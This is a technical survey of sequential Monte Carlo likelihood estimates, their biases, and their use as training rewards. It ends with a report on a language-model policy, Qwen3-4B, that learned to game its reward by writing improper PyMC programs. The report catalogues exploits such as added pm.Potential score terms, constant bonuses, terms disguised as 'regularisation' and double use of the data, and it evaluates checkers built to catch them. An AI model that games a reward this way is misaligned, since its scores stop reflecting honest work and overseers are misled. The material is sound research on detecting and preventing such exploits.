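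min{1, [prior(m′) Z(m′)] / [prior(m) Z(m)]}

In the long run, a Metropolis-Hastings sampler over programs visits each program in proportion to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood Z, so it samples from the posterior. The pseudo-marginal version replaces Z with the SMC estimate Z-hat. It runs SMC once for each proposal and keeps the current program's estimate until it accepts a move. The long-run frequencies remain exactly right with any number of particles.

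Doucet, Pitt and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo*, set out the proof. Let u stand for all the random numbers in an SMC run and g(u) for their density. The algorithm is an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings chain on pairs (m, u), and it visits them in proportion to

prior(m) g(u) Z-hat(m, u)

Integrating over u replaces Z-hat with its mean, which is Z(m) because Z-hat is unbiased. The total for each program is therefore prior(m) Z(m), as required. The acceptance rule uses the ratio of the estimates themselves, so the logarithm does not affect the result.

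The chain would spend equal time on the two models of equal Z, although the variances of their log estimates are 0.2 and 2. Most estimates for the noisier model are too low, so the chain often rejects that model. When the chain accepts it, the estimate tends to be high and the chain tends to stay for a long time. If the log errors of new estimates are normal with variance s² and mean −s²/2, those of the estimates the chain holds are normal with mean +s²/2. For the noisier model, s² is 2, so new log estimates are on average 1 nat too low and held ones 1 nat too high.

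Long stays at one state make the algorithm slower. *MCMC for State Space models* (2025) calls this stickiness and cites a proof that the pseudo-marginal algorithm is never as efficient as the same algorithm with the exact likelihood. If every proposal were as good as the current state, the exact algorithm would accept them all. The pseudo-marginal algorithm would accept 40% if the errors in its log-likelihood estimates were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2, and only 3% if the standard deviation were 3.

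More particles reduce the stickiness but add computation to each step, so an intermediate number is best. Doucet and colleagues recommend choosing the number so that the standard deviation of the log estimate is about 1.0 if the exact algorithm would be efficient, 1.7 if it would be inefficient, and 1.2 if its efficiency is unknown. Later work has largely followed this advice. *Adaptive Pseudo-Marginal Algorithm* (2025) tunes the number of particles to reach 1.16, which took about 200 particles in each of ten searches. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) recommends 1.2 to 1.3 and notes that noisier estimates slow convergence but leave the results valid. In a worked example in *Getting Started with Particle Metropolis-Hastings for Inference in Nonlinear Dynamical Models* (2015), 200 particles gave a standard deviation of 1.2, while 50 gave 2.6.

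These recommendations assume that errors in the log estimate are normal, with the same spread at every parameter value. *Large Sample Asymptotics of the Pseudo-Marginal Method* (2018) notes that the spread varies in practice, and that users usually choose the number of particles by testing one good parameter value. Sherlock argues that users should look at the relative variance of Z-hat instead of the variance of its logarithm. His bounds show that the relative variance governs the algorithm's efficiency. In one of his examples, the log estimate has a variance of 1.14, close to the usual target, but Z-hat has infinite variance and so do the averages computed from the chain.

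This guidance is unsuitable for a policy rewarded with the log estimate. A standard deviation of 1.2 in the log estimate implies an average error of about −0.72 nats, which is harmless in Metropolis–Hastings but directly lowers the policy's reward, by an amount that varies between programs. The proof that pseudo-marginal chains are exact also doesn't cover adaptive samplers. With PyMC's sampler, a pseudo-marginal chain would visit programs in proportion to the mean of Z-hat, which may differ somewhat from Z.

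### Policies that sample in proportion to Z

Some policies are trained to write each program with probability proportional to Z (times a prior, left out here for simplicity), as the Metropolis–Hastings chain does. One method adds the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, to the expected reward. The best policy then writes each program with probability proportional to exp(r(m)), rather than always writing the top program.

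If the reward is the exact log Z, the policy samples models in proportion to Z, as intended. If the reward is the log estimate, it samples them in proportion to exp(E[log Z-hat]), or roughly Z exp(−s²/2), where s² is the variance of log Z-hat. The two models of equal Z would then appear 71% and 29% of the time instead of equally often. The entropy term weakens the preference for low variance but doesn't remove it.

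Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are policies designed for this kind of sampling. A common way to train them, introduced in *Trajectory balance* (2022), minimises a squared difference of logarithms. When there is only one way to build each program, the loss is

[log c + log P(m) − log Z-hat(m)]²

where c is a learned constant. A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean of its noisy target, so log c + log P(m) settles at the mean of log Z-hat. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) states this for random rewards in general. Training effectively replaces the log reward by its expectation. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) gives another route to the same result, by showing that this loss, applied to the policy's own samples, corresponds to a policy gradient with a constant baseline.

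The pseudo-marginal algorithm is exact because its chain can keep a high estimate and stay where it is, which compensates for the low estimates. This exactness does not carry over to training a policy, because the policy gets a new estimate each time it writes a program and the loss averages the logarithms of these estimates.

Random rewards are safe for these losses when the estimate of the log-reward is unbiased. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) gives the example of a log-likelihood computed from a random part of the dataset and scaled up. When the parameters are fixed, the log-likelihood is a sum over data points, so the scaled partial sum is unbiased. The log marginal likelihood has an integral inside the logarithm, and averaging the logarithms of SMC estimates does not recover its value.

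Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the marginal likelihood integral. Their policy samples a formula to describe a dataset, along with values for the formula's constants and the noise level. With these fixed, the prior and the likelihood can be computed exactly, so the reward contains no Monte Carlo error. If training succeeds, the policy samples formulas and constants from their joint posterior. When the constants are ignored, each formula has probability proportional to its prior times its marginal likelihood. However, the policy has to learn a posterior distribution over the constants of every formula, a task SMC would otherwise handle.

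Unbiasedness is also enough if the training rule uses Z-hat without a logarithm. The simplest such rule uses Z-hat itself as the reward, so r(m) is exactly Z(m). This ranks programs correctly on one fixed dataset. It fails when the data change from prompt to prompt, as in the coin experiment, because the program with the true probabilities may not have the highest average Z. A program that always predicts three heads has Z = 1 for that sequence and 0 for the others. Three heads come up a quarter of the time, so its average reward is 0.25, while the uniform-prior program, which has the true probabilities, averages 0.167.

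To train a policy to sample programs in proportion to Z on a fixed dataset, a trainer can instead draw programs from the policy, weight each by Z-hat/P(m), and raise its log-probability in proportion to that weight. The average update is Σₘ Z(m) ∇log P(m), and the best policy under this rule is exactly proportional to Z, regardless of the noise. However, a difference of 10 nats in log marginal likelihood is a factor of 22,000 in Z, so a few samples can dominate the update.

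## Experiments that fit models by maximising the log estimate

Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have fitted models by maximising the log estimate. They choose each model's structure in advance, and training changes only numerical parameters, such as neural network weights. This is easier than writing programs, because software can use the model's formula to differentiate the log estimate and work out how each parameter should change.

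### Filtering variational objectives

Maddison and colleagues train a model and a proposal together. The model, with parameters θ, describes how a hidden state evolves and produces observations. The proposal, with parameters φ, is the distribution from which the particle filter draws each particle's next state, and it can depend on the newest observation. At each training step, they run the filter on a few sequences, compute the log estimate for each, and adjust θ and φ slightly to raise these estimates. They call the expected log estimate the filtering variational objective (FIVO).

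Z does not depend on the proposal, so changing φ can raise the objective only by narrowing the gap between the mean log estimate and log Z. Changing θ can raise the objective either by narrowing this gap or by raising Z.

Two older objectives are special cases of FIVO. With one particle, FIVO becomes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the usual objective for neural networks with hidden variables. With several particles but no resampling, it becomes the importance weighted auto-encoder (IWAE) bound.

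*Variational Sequential Monte Carlo* (2017) and *Auto-Encoding Sequential Monte Carlo* (2017) independently proposed the same objective. *Variational Sequential Monte Carlo* treats the filter as a family of approximations to the posterior that become more accurate with more computation. *Auto-Encoding Sequential Monte Carlo* shows that the average log estimate falls below log Z by a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This follows from the second unbiasedness proof, where Z-hat = Z · f(u)/g(u). Taking logarithms and averaging over runs gives log Z minus the divergence of the actual procedure g from the imaginary procedure f.

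Training can fail if the model and proposal disagree too much. *Nonlinear Evolution via Spatially-Dependent Linear Dynamics for Electrophysiology and Calcium Data* (2018) reports that numerical problems in the importance weights kept the auto-encoding version from converging when the model and the proposal used separate networks for the hidden state's evolution. The paper's experiments use one network for both.

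### The gradient and its resampling term

Differentiating through the particles' movements is straightforward. The software writes a normal draw as its mean plus its standard deviation times a noise term, so with the noise held fixed, the particle's position changes smoothly with the parameters. Resampling is harder to differentiate through because it switches suddenly between particles, which made the likelihood curves jagged in the earlier measurements.

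With a fixed resampling schedule, the full gradient is

∇E[log Z-hat] = E[ ∇ log Z-hat + Σₜ log(Z-hat/Z-hatₜ) Σᵢ ∇ log Wₜⁱ ]

The sums run over the resampling steps t and the N slots i. Z-hatₜ is the running estimate after step t, and Wₜⁱ is the normalised weight of the particle that resampling copies into slot i. The term ∇ log Z-hat treats the resampling choices as fixed. The double sum is a policy gradient, with each resampling choice as an action and the log estimate for all later observations as its reward. This sum is very noisy because all N choices at a step share one reward. Maddison and colleagues found that it often increased the gradient's variance by six orders of magnitude, so they left it out of their main experiments.

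A small example shows what can go wrong without it. A hidden quantity is A or B with equal probability and never changes. The first observation has probability θ under A and 1 − θ under B, and the second has probability 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B. The marginal likelihood is therefore Z = ½(0.9 − 0.8θ). At θ = 0.5 the gradient of log Z is −1.6, so gradient ascent would lower θ.

Suppose the filter has many particles, half of them on each value, and resamples after the first observation. The mean first weight is ½[θ + (1 − θ)] = ½, whatever θ is, and the second weights do not contain θ. With the resampling choices held fixed, the gradient is therefore zero, and training never changes θ. But θ does matter, because it determines how many particles at B survive resampling to account for the second observation. More particles would not fix this error, since it comes from the missing gradient term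 rather than noise.

### The 2017 results

Maddison and colleagues compared the three objectives on variational recurrent neural networks, which have a random hidden state at each time step. Four of the five datasets contained music, with each of 88 notes either on or off at each step. The fifth was TIMIT, which contains 6,300 short speech recordings. To keep the amount of computation comparable, they trained the ELBO models on batches of 4N sequences and the others on batches of four.

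The table gives their test scores, where higher is better. Music scores are in nats per time step. Speech scores are for the larger network, in nats per recording, relative to a smaller network trained with the ELBO.

| Particles | Objective | Nottingham | JSB | MuseData | Piano-midi.de | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ELBO | −3.00 | −8.60 | −7.15 | −7.81 | 10,438 |
| 4 | IWAE | −2.75 | −7.86 | −7.20 | −7.86 | 11,054 |
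| 4 | FIVO | −2.68 | −6.90 | −6.20 | −7.76 | 17,822 |
| 8 | ELBO | −3.01 | −8.61 | −7.19 | −7.83 | 9,819 |
| 8 | IWAE | −2.90 | −7.40 | −7.15 | −7.84 | 11,623 |
| 8 | FIVO | −2.77 | −6.79 | −6.12 | −7.45 | 21,449 |
| 16 | ELBO | −3.02 | −8.63 | −7.18 | −7.85 | 9,918 |
| 16 | IWAE | −2.85 | −7.41 | −7.13 | −7.79 | 13,069 |
| 16 | FIVO | −2.58 | −6.72 | −5.89 | −7.43 | 21,536 |

FIVO with four particles beat both alternatives with sixteen particles on every dataset. On MuseData with sixteen particles, it beat IWAE by 1.24 nats per time step.

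These scores are lower bounds on log Z, because nobody can compute Z exactly for such networks. Maddison and colleagues scored the FIVO models with a 128-particle filter and reported the highest of three bounds for each ELBO or IWAE model. A higher score could mean a better model, or a model and proposal that bring the bound closer to log Z.

The scores also depended on the sampler. In a representative run on Nottingham, the FIVO model's score rose during training while its ELBO and IWAE scores got worse. Maddison and colleagues suspect that its proposal learned to generate many poor states because resampling discards them with little harm to the score. The same proposal performs badly without resampling.

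One result supports the prediction that a noisy log estimate favours models that are easy to sample. In networks trained with the ELBO on the JSB chorales, the proposal collapsed towards the prior, a known sign that the model has stopped using its hidden state. Such a model is easy to sample because every particle explains the data equally well. Networks trained with FIVO kept using their hidden state and scored higher.

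Maddison and colleagues also trained networks with the resampling term, using a baseline to reduce its variance. These networks did much worse on every dataset, and many never improved on their random starting point. Omitting the term biases the gradient, but in these experiments the noise from including it did more damage.

### Smooth versions of resampling

Researchers still usually drop the resampling term. Cumlin and Chatterjee (2026), in *Differentiable Systematic Resampling for Variational Sequential Monte Carlo*, propose making the choice of parents smooth during training. Their method keeps the evenly spaced pointers of systematic resampling, but makes each new particle a weighted average of the old ones, with most of the weight on the particle under the pointer.

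Suppose three particles have weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and a pointer falls at 0.38. Ordinary resampling copies the second particle. With the paper's default smoothing, the new particle is about 95% the second particle, 4% the first and 1% the third. These percentages change smoothly with the weights, so the gradient can include the effect of resampling.

Averaging particles makes the estimate of Z biased, so its expected logarithm is no longer guaranteed to be below log Z. An average of two particles in different modes can also fall between the modes, where the posterior has almost no probability. Cumlin and Chatterjee reduce this problem by sorting the particles so that neighbours in the stack are usually close together in space.

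They tested the method with 25 particles against training that drops the resampling term. On a four-dimensional linear Gaussian model, training recovered the matrix that governs the hidden state's motion with an error of 0.035 when the term was dropped and 0.019 with smooth resampling. But the two trained models tracked the hidden state equally well when run with 1,000 particles and ordinary resampling.

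Their other tests measured tracking error on the chaotic Lorenz-63 system and on recorded handwriting. When the measurement noise was low, smooth resampling reduced the mean squared error by 22% on Lorenz-63 and 12% on handwriting. With high noise, it reduced the error by a factor of 4.5 on Lorenz-63 and by 19% on handwriting.

Some of this gain may come from steadier training rather than from the missing term. On Lorenz-63, the proposal's gradients were on average about a quarter as large with smooth resampling. Training that dropped the term became unstable with 200 particles and gave worse results than with 25.

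### When more particles weaken the proposal's training

More particles bring the objective closer to log Z, but they can make it harder to train a good proposal. Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, prove this for IWAE, which has no resampling. They use the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is its average divided by its standard deviation.

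By the half-variance rule, the objective with N particles is roughly log Z − v/(2N), where v is the relative variance of one weight. Only v depends on the proposal, so for large N the proposal's average gradient shrinks like 1/N. The random error in that gradient shrinks more slowly, like 1/√N, so its signal-to-noise ratio falls like 1/√N. For the model's parameters, the average gradient approaches the gradient of log Z, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows like √N. Averaging the gradients of several independent log estimates improves both ratios.

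With more particles, the proposal's average gradient points more directly towards the proposal with the smallest weight variance, which is the best one for estimating Z. In the paper's experiments, the loss of signal outweighed this benefit.

Rainforth and colleagues checked the theory on a model with an exact answer. Each observation x is normal around a hidden value z, and z is normal around an unknown mean μ, all in 20 dimensions with variance 1. They estimated the gradients 10,000 times per setting. The signal-to-noise ratio of the proposal's gradient fell at the predicted rate from the first particle onward. The ratio for the model's gradient fell at first and rose only with more particles, because the average one-particle gradient for μ had the opposite sign to the gradient with many particles.

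The gradient of the exact log Z is half the distance from μ to x, so it moves μ towards the data. With one particle, the average gradient of the log estimate is the distance from μ to the centre of the proposal, so it moves μ towards the proposal's draws. If the proposal is slightly inaccurate, training changes the model to fit the proposal, even when that makes the model worse.

They also trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 64 samples per image. One of their alternatives trained the model on a single 64-sample log estimate and the proposal on the average of four 16-sample log estimates. It reached −85.68 nats on the 64-sample bound, compared with −86.11 for IWAE, which was trained directly on that bound. With 5,000 samples, the scores were −84.40 and −84.52, a difference within the variation between runs. The gain therefore came mainly from a better proposal,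 and any improvement in the model was too small to detect.

The same reasoning applies to a policy's preference for programs that are easy to sample. With four times as many particles, that preference is a quarter as large but the noise in each score only halves, so detecting the preference takes about four times as many scored programs. True differences in log Z stay the same size, so they become easier to detect.

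### Why a good proposal may not be enough

FIVO can stay below log Z even with the best possible proposal. Maddison and colleagues guarantee that the gap can close only if each new observation, given the earlier ones, carries no further information about the earlier hidden states. Most models violate this condition, so greedy resampling can keep the gap open.

Lawson, Tucker and colleagues (2018), in *Twisted Variational Sequential Monte Carlo*, built an extreme case. A hidden value takes ten random steps, and the only observation, x, comes at the end. The ideal proposal draws each path from the posterior, so it already steers particles towards x. Before the last step, the weight of a path z is

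p(z) / p(z | x) = p(x) / p(x | z)

Resampling therefore favours the paths that make the observation least likely. If x has probability density 0.2 given one particle's path and 0.05 given another's, the second particle gets four times the weight of the first. Without resampling, the weights even out at the last step and the estimate is exact, but resampling before that step makes the estimate worse.

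The remedy is a look-ahead function r, which estimates how likely the future data are given a particle's current position. The filter multiplies each particle's weight by r before resampling and divides it out at the next step. If r equals p(x | z), every weight in this example becomes p(x), and resampling does no harm. At the last step r is 1, so the final estimate of Z is still unbiased. Lawson and colleagues learn r along with the model and proposal, and call the method twisted variational SMC.

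Dropping the resampling gradient works badly here, because the purpose of r is to change which particles survive. On the ten-step problem, training without that gradient soon diverged. Learning r with the noisy policy-gradient term, smooth resampling or temporal difference learning reduced the gap. Temporal difference learning was the fastest of the three when training all the parts together. The probability of all the remaining data equals the probability of the next observation times the expected probability of everything after it, and this method adjusts r to make the two sides agree at every step, without differentiating through resampling.

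The method did not improve results on real data. Lawson and colleagues trained the same kind of recurrent network on the music and speech datasets and compared it with the four-particle FIVO results from 2017. The twisted version tied on JSB and did worse on the other four datasets, scoring −6.64 against −6.20 on MuseData and 51,194 against 59,058 nats per recording on speech. Setting r to 1 everywhere recovers the ordinary filter, so in principle the twisted version should do at least as well. Lawson and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in optimising r.

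Maddison and colleagues had tried a simpler change, giving the proposal access to future observations. With IWAE, this raised the training score on JSB from −5.77 to −4.63. With FIVO, it helped on three of the five datasets and hurt on two. Using future observations in the proposal is of limited value if the resampling step doesn't use them too.

### Searching with scores alone

In the January 2026 experiments, Kitagawa searched for the drift variance with the highest likelihood between 0.005 and 0.025, in the linear model where a Kalman filter gives the exact answer. The search used no gradients, only the noisy log estimates at the drift variances it had already tried, much as a policy receives only the scores of its programs.

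The method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a smooth random curve called a Gaussian process to the scores so far. The fit gives each drift variance a mean score and a standard deviation that measures the remaining uncertainty. The search next runs the filter at the drift variance where the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is highest, so it tries both promising values and poorly explored ones. Kitagawa started with five values, ran 100 further iterations, and repeated the search 100 times.

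With the best settings, the root-mean-square error in the drift variance was 0.0007 after ten iterations and 0.0005 after 100, which is about 4% of the exact best value of near 0.013. One of the more accurate settings had a typical log-likelihood error of about 0.03 nats. The worst setting used too smooth a curve and too much noise, and its error after 100 iterations was 0.012, more than half the width of the search range. Kitagawa could identify the good settings because the exact answer was available.

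The search chooses the peak of the fitted mean, which combines information from neighbouring runs, so one lucky score has little effect. This avoids much of the inflation that comes from keeping the highest single estimate, but it does not remove the downward bias of the log estimate. The method also relies on nearby parameter values having similar likelihoods. Programs have no such natural ordering, and changing one line can change Z completely.

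### Estimating the gradient instead of the likelihood

Training can also follow the gradient of log Z without maximising the log estimate. With the data fixed, this gradient equals the posterior average of ∇ log[π(x)L(x)], which weighted particles can estimate. Cuin, Carbone and colleagues (2026) use SMC this way in *Efficient Stochastic Optimisation via Sequential Monte Carlo*. After each change to the parameters, they move and reweight the existing particles to match the new distribution instead of starting a new sampling run.

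This approach is also biased, because it estimates the average by dividing by the sum of the random weights. For plain importance sampling with a fixed proposal, the estimate is exactly the gradient of log Z-hat, as a formula in Rainforth and colleagues shows. So avoiding the logarithm does not by itself remove the error. Cuin and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version with exact averages and leave the bias with finitely many particles to future work.

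Large parameter changes also make the weights uneven. In a simple normal model, the effective sample size is N exp(−cγ²), where γ is the step size and c depends on the gradient. If a step gives an effective sample size of 90% of N, a step twice as long gives 66%. Cuin and colleagues suggest shortening the steps when the effective sample size gets low.

Most of the paper's experiments tune a generative model to produce samples with high reward, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original. The paper distinguishes the reward on the training particles from the reward on fresh samples from the current model. In a baseline method without weights, the particles lagged behind the changing model, so their reward was often a poor estimate of the model's true average reward. The weighted particles tracked that average closely in the two-dimensional tests. On MNIST, both methods raised the reward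 on fresh samples.

Another experiment maximises the marginal likelihood of a blurred image. The unknown is the sharp image, and the parameter θ sets how strongly the prior penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The weighted method gave sharper reconstructions with lower error than the unweighted baseline.

### From fixed families to free programs

The deblurring model illustrates how a fixed model family protects against false gains in marginal likelihood. Its prior is C(θ) exp(−e^θ TV(x)), where TV(x) measures the differences between neighbouring pixels and C(θ) makes the prior total 1. Without C(θ), lowering θ would always raise the apparent marginal likelihood, because a lower θ weakens the penalty on every image. Training would then keep lowering θ instead of finding the right penalty strength. Cuin and colleagues include the constant, and their parameter updates cannot remove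 it. A policy that writes its own programs could omit it and get a higher score.

The recurrent networks in the 2017 experiments and Kitagawa's time-series model are also proper at every parameter setting, so neither study tests likelihood hacking. For such models, maximising the log estimate can produce useful results with as few as four particles if the sampler suits the model. Maddison and colleagues trained a proposal for each model, whereas PyMC's sampler uses the same general moves for every program. A policy can also change how many unknowns a program has and how they depend on one another. The noise in the estimate can therefore differ far more between two programs than between two settings of one network, and the policy may gain more by choosing programs that are easy to sample.

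## Reinforcement learning experiments with language models that write statistical models

Training a policy to write whole programs allows likelihood hacking, which the fitting experiments did not allow. Karwowski and colleagues trained such a policy on three coin flips and examined the highest-scoring programs.

### Two training runs on three coin flips

The experiments used the setup described earlier, in which Qwen3-4B wrote PyMC programs in groups of 160 and each program's reward was the log of its 500-particle marginal likelihood estimate, capped at 20 nats. The experimenters trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and adjusts a much smaller set of added ones. They did two runs with different random seeds.

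| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs written | 23,053 | 22,257 |
| Programs that ran | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with `pm.Potential` | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Rewards above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Rewards at the 20-nat cap | 5 | 12 |
| Highest share flagged in one check of M | 12.5% | 20.0% |

The 106 positive rewards are the clearest evidence of likelihood hacking. If a program's score comes only from a proper likelihood for the flips, its log estimate cannot exceed zero, even in a lucky run. Every program that scored above 3 nats contained an added score term.

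This argument does not cover proper programs that use `pm.Potential` to write a custom prior. For example, adding log(2p) to the uniform-prior coin model changes its prior density to 2p, which still integrates to 1. PyMC's documentation puts potential terms in the same part of the log-score as the observations, so they enter the SMC weights. After three heads, a particle at p = 0.9 would have a weight of 1.31. A run on such a program could therefore, in principle, score slightly above zero by chance. But Z is still at most 1, so for an unbiased sampler, Markov's inequality limits the chance of scoring 3 nats or more to 5% and the chance of scoring 20 nats or more to about 1 in 500 million.

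Karwowski and colleagues also audited the positive-reward programs numerically. They included one from each run's interrupted last step, which brought the total to 108. For 86 of these programs, they found either direct evidence that M was not 1 or a lower bound on M that implied it. The other 22 remained unresolved, possibly because steep score terms make M hard to compute.

It is harder to tell how much training contributed. For a baseline, the experimenters ran an exploit classifier on 1,400 programs from seven untrained language models, and it flagged 11 programs (0.79%). Qwen3-4B was not among the seven models, and the classifier looked for any kind of exploit, while the 4.6% and 3.6% in the table count every use of `pm.Potential`, whether or not it raised the score. The coin prompt listed `pm.Potential` as allowed, which probably encouraged its use from the start. One program in the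 paper's catalogue of exploits scored 7.62 nats at step 0, presumably before the first update.

Karwowski and colleagues write in their abstract that training drove violation rates well above the untrained baseline. The differences between the two measurements weaken the evidence for this. The policy clearly wrote programs with violations early, and the reward heavily favoured them. If one program in a group of 160 scores 20 nats and the others average −1.94, its advantage is about 21.8. The honest program's average lead over the fair coin is only 0.14 nats. Programs with violations were rare, however. The first run had 145 groups and 64 positive rewards, so at least 81 groups had no positive reward.

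### How a program inflates its score

An improper program can raise its probability for every sequence of flips at once. In the simplest exploit in the catalogue, the program adds −log(0.0001) − log(0.9999), a constant of 9.21 nats. This multiplies Z by 10,000 for every sequence, so if the rest of the program is proper, M is 10,000. The program scored 8.39 nats, but without the constant it would have scored −0.82, a possible score for a proper coin model.

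Other exploits add a term that depends on the coin's bias, p. One program adds 10 nats when p is close to 0.5 and subtracts 1,000 nats otherwise, which earned it a reward of 5.36. A fair coin gives any three flips a log-probability of −2.08, so this reward is consistent with a band around 0.5 that holds about 8% of the prior probability.

Some added terms have harmless-sounding names, such as one program's "regularisation" term, −10 log(|p − 0.5| + 10⁻⁶). With the program's prior, the exact log Z is about 120 nats for every sequence, and nearly all of Z comes from values of p within a few millionths of 0.5. The closest of 500 prior draws would typically be about 0.001 from 0.5, so plain importance sampling would give an estimate of roughly 60 nats. SMC can thus underestimate log Z for an exploit as well as for a legitimate model, although the 20-nat cap would remove the difference here.

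Programs can also become improper by using the data twice, but this doesn't always raise the score. If the uniform-prior coin program observes the same three flips twice, it squares their likelihood. Z falls from 1/4 to 1/7 when all three flips match and from 1/12 to 1/105 when they don't, so M is 12/35, or about 0.34, and the average reward drops by 1.4 nats. With continuous data, using the data twice can raise the score because densities can be far above 1. Karwowski and colleagues count any program with M different from 1 as likelihood hacking, whether its score goes up or down.

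For coin flips, double use raises the reward when the program reads the flips before scoring them. The policy never sees the flips, but its program receives them as an argument. One generated program computes each flip's chance of heads from the flip itself, using a formula that gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails if the computer handles the infinities correctly. Every sequence then has Z = 1, so M is 8 and the reward is always zero. That is 1.94 nats better than the honest program's average, but it is not positive, so the table's count of positive rewards would not include it. A program that never scores the flips would get the same result.

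A program's reward can also stay below zero when it adds a weak score term. One program adds log(d + 1), where d is the number of flips. This added 1.39 nats for three flips, but the program's reward was −0.51.

### How reliable is the check on M?

Every five steps, the experimenters applied the eight-sequence check on M, with its tolerance of 0.05, to between 5 and 10 programs. In both runs, it flagged one of eight programs by step 5. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.3% and 53%, so these small checks can show that improper programs existed but not how common they were.

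The check has noise of its own. For the honest program with 500 prior draws per sequence, the standard deviation of 0.019 given earlier is the square root of the summed variances of the eight Z-hats:

2 × (1/4)² × (9/7)/500 + 6 × (1/12)² × (13/35)/500 = 0.00035

and the standard deviation is about 0.019. The tolerance of 0.05 is 2.7 times as large, so the honest program would fail about 0.8% of the time.

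Other proper programs can be noisier. If the weights lie between 0 and 1, the variance of each Z-hat is at most Z(1 − Z)/500. These variances sum to at most 0.875/500 over the eight sequences, so the standard deviation of the estimated M can reach 0.042. A program reaches that limit if it draws three hidden fair flips and gives the data probability 1 if the flips match it and 0 otherwise. This program is proper, but it would fail the check about 23% of the time.

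Larger audits give a better idea of how often programs are improper. In six training runs on three-flip data without any checker, the test on M flagged 11 of 961 sampled programs, or 1.1%. Most of the 11 are probably improper. A false-alarm rate of 0.8% would account for seven or eight of them, but the same test flagged none of 638 programs from three runs with a checker, where that rate would have produced about five false alarms. The real false-alarm rate is therefore probably lower.

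A test that takes less compute evaluates the added score terms at single posterior draws, without integrating over the unknowns. It misses two kinds of exploit in the catalogue, whose added terms come to about zero at any single draw but still inflate the integral. The full test detects them, but the number of SMC runs it needs doubles with every additional flip, so 20 flips would need about a million runs per program.

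### A language in which M is always 1

Karwowski and colleagues also designed a small programming language that rules out improper programs altogether. It has three restrictions:

- The program must score each data point exactly once, and cannot use the data point for anything else before that.
- It cannot add free terms to the score.
- It cannot add two distributions together, because the sum would total 2. Weighted mixtures, which total 1, are still available.

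They prove that every program in this language has M = 1. With two data points, the program scores y₂ with a proper distribution for any values of the unknowns and of y₁, so summing over all possible y₂ gives 1. The remaining score, for y₁, also sums to 1. Averaging over the unknowns keeps the total at 1 because their prior sums to 1. The full proof repeats this reasoning for each construct in the language. If the distribution for y₂ could depend on y₂ itself, as in the program that reads the flips first, its probabilities would no longer have to sum to 1.

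With this restriction, the language can still express regressions and programs that choose between two models at random. After scoring a data point, a program may use that point freely, for example to predict the next one.

For a program with M = 1, the average exact score is a constant minus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as mentioned earlier. If q(y) is the probability the program assigns to dataset y, and the data really come from a distribution h, then

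E[log q(y)] = E[log h(y)] − KL(h‖q), where KL(h‖q) = Σ h(y) log[h(y)/q(y)]

The divergence is the average amount by which the true distribution's log-probability exceeds the program's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the coin experiment, the flips are all alike half the time, and their true probability is then twice what it would be under a fair coin. Otherwise it is two thirds of the fair-coin probability. The divergence is therefore ½ log 2 + ½ log(2/3), or 0.14 nats, which equals the honest program's average lead.

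### What changes when SMC replaces the exact score

The theorem and the identity both concern exact Z. With SMC, the average reward becomes

E[log h(y)] − KL(h‖q) − b

where b is the average amount by which the log estimate falls short of log Z. Apart from the small bias that adaptive samplers can introduce, b is never negative. So no program in the safe language can average more than −1.94 nats on the coin task, even with a very noisy sampler. The protection against inflated averages survives the switch to SMC.

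The shortfall b may change the ranking of programs, because a policy can also raise its reward by choosing models that are easier to sample, which reduces b. This hardly matters for the honest coin program, but the 0.91-nat shortfall in one of Kitagawa's experiments is more than six times the divergence between the honest program and the fair coin.

Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They leave models with intractable likelihoods to future work and warn that approximate inference would allow new attacks that exploit failures of the inference algorithm. They also note that checking a program's text cannot prevent numerical failures such as overflow.

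### The checkers in practice

SafePyMC checks a PyMC model before inference. It rejects models that contain `pm.Potential`, use custom log-densities without constraints, or fail to connect their observations to the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted the honest coin program. This was an easy test because the experimenters took the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, where added score terms dominate. Testing a single honest program also gives little evidence about wrongful rejections. On 37,339 valid programs from several training runs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had positive rewards. It can't catch every exploit, since Python code can alter a model while the program is running.

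SafeStan applies the same ideas to Stan, a modelling language with a more restrictive syntax. To see how much SafeStan's restrictions would limit ordinary modellers, Karwowski and colleagues had a language model translate 1,163 published Stan models. They found that 62% were compatible with no changes or only mechanical ones, and checked these by running the original and translated versions. The most common obstacle was an improper prior, which leaves a model without a valid marginal likelihood anyway. They project that 79.5% would be compatible if the models had proper priors and a mixture command were built in.

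They then used two kinds of checker during training, each for 12 steps. In the first experiment, software translated the PyMC programs into Stan so that a lightweight version of SafeStan could check them. The policy wrote 4,800 programs, of which 250 failed to run. The checker and a simple text filter penalised eight of the rest. Five were penalised for mentioning `pm.Potential` in a comment, which has no effect on the score. The other three contained real violations, including added score terms and branches that depended on the data.

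In the other experiment, GPT-5.2 judged 9,203 programs that had run. It labelled 9,198 as honest and five as likelihood hacking. Three of the five received a penalty of 100 nats because the judge's confidence was at least 0.8. One of these three had added log(1 + exp(−dn)) to its score. With d = 3 and n at least 1, the bonus is at most 0.049 nats, so the check on M would normally let it pass. Reading the code can therefore catch exploits that are too small for the numerical test.

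The judge could also label a program as evaluator hacking, meaning that the program games the reward while remaining a proper model, but it never used this label. This is only weak evidence that the policy was not exploiting SMC errors, because a program that is easy to sample looks like any other honest program. A preference for such programs would show up only in a comparison of many programs and their sampling errors. The policy also had almost nothing to gain from exploiting these errors on the coin task.

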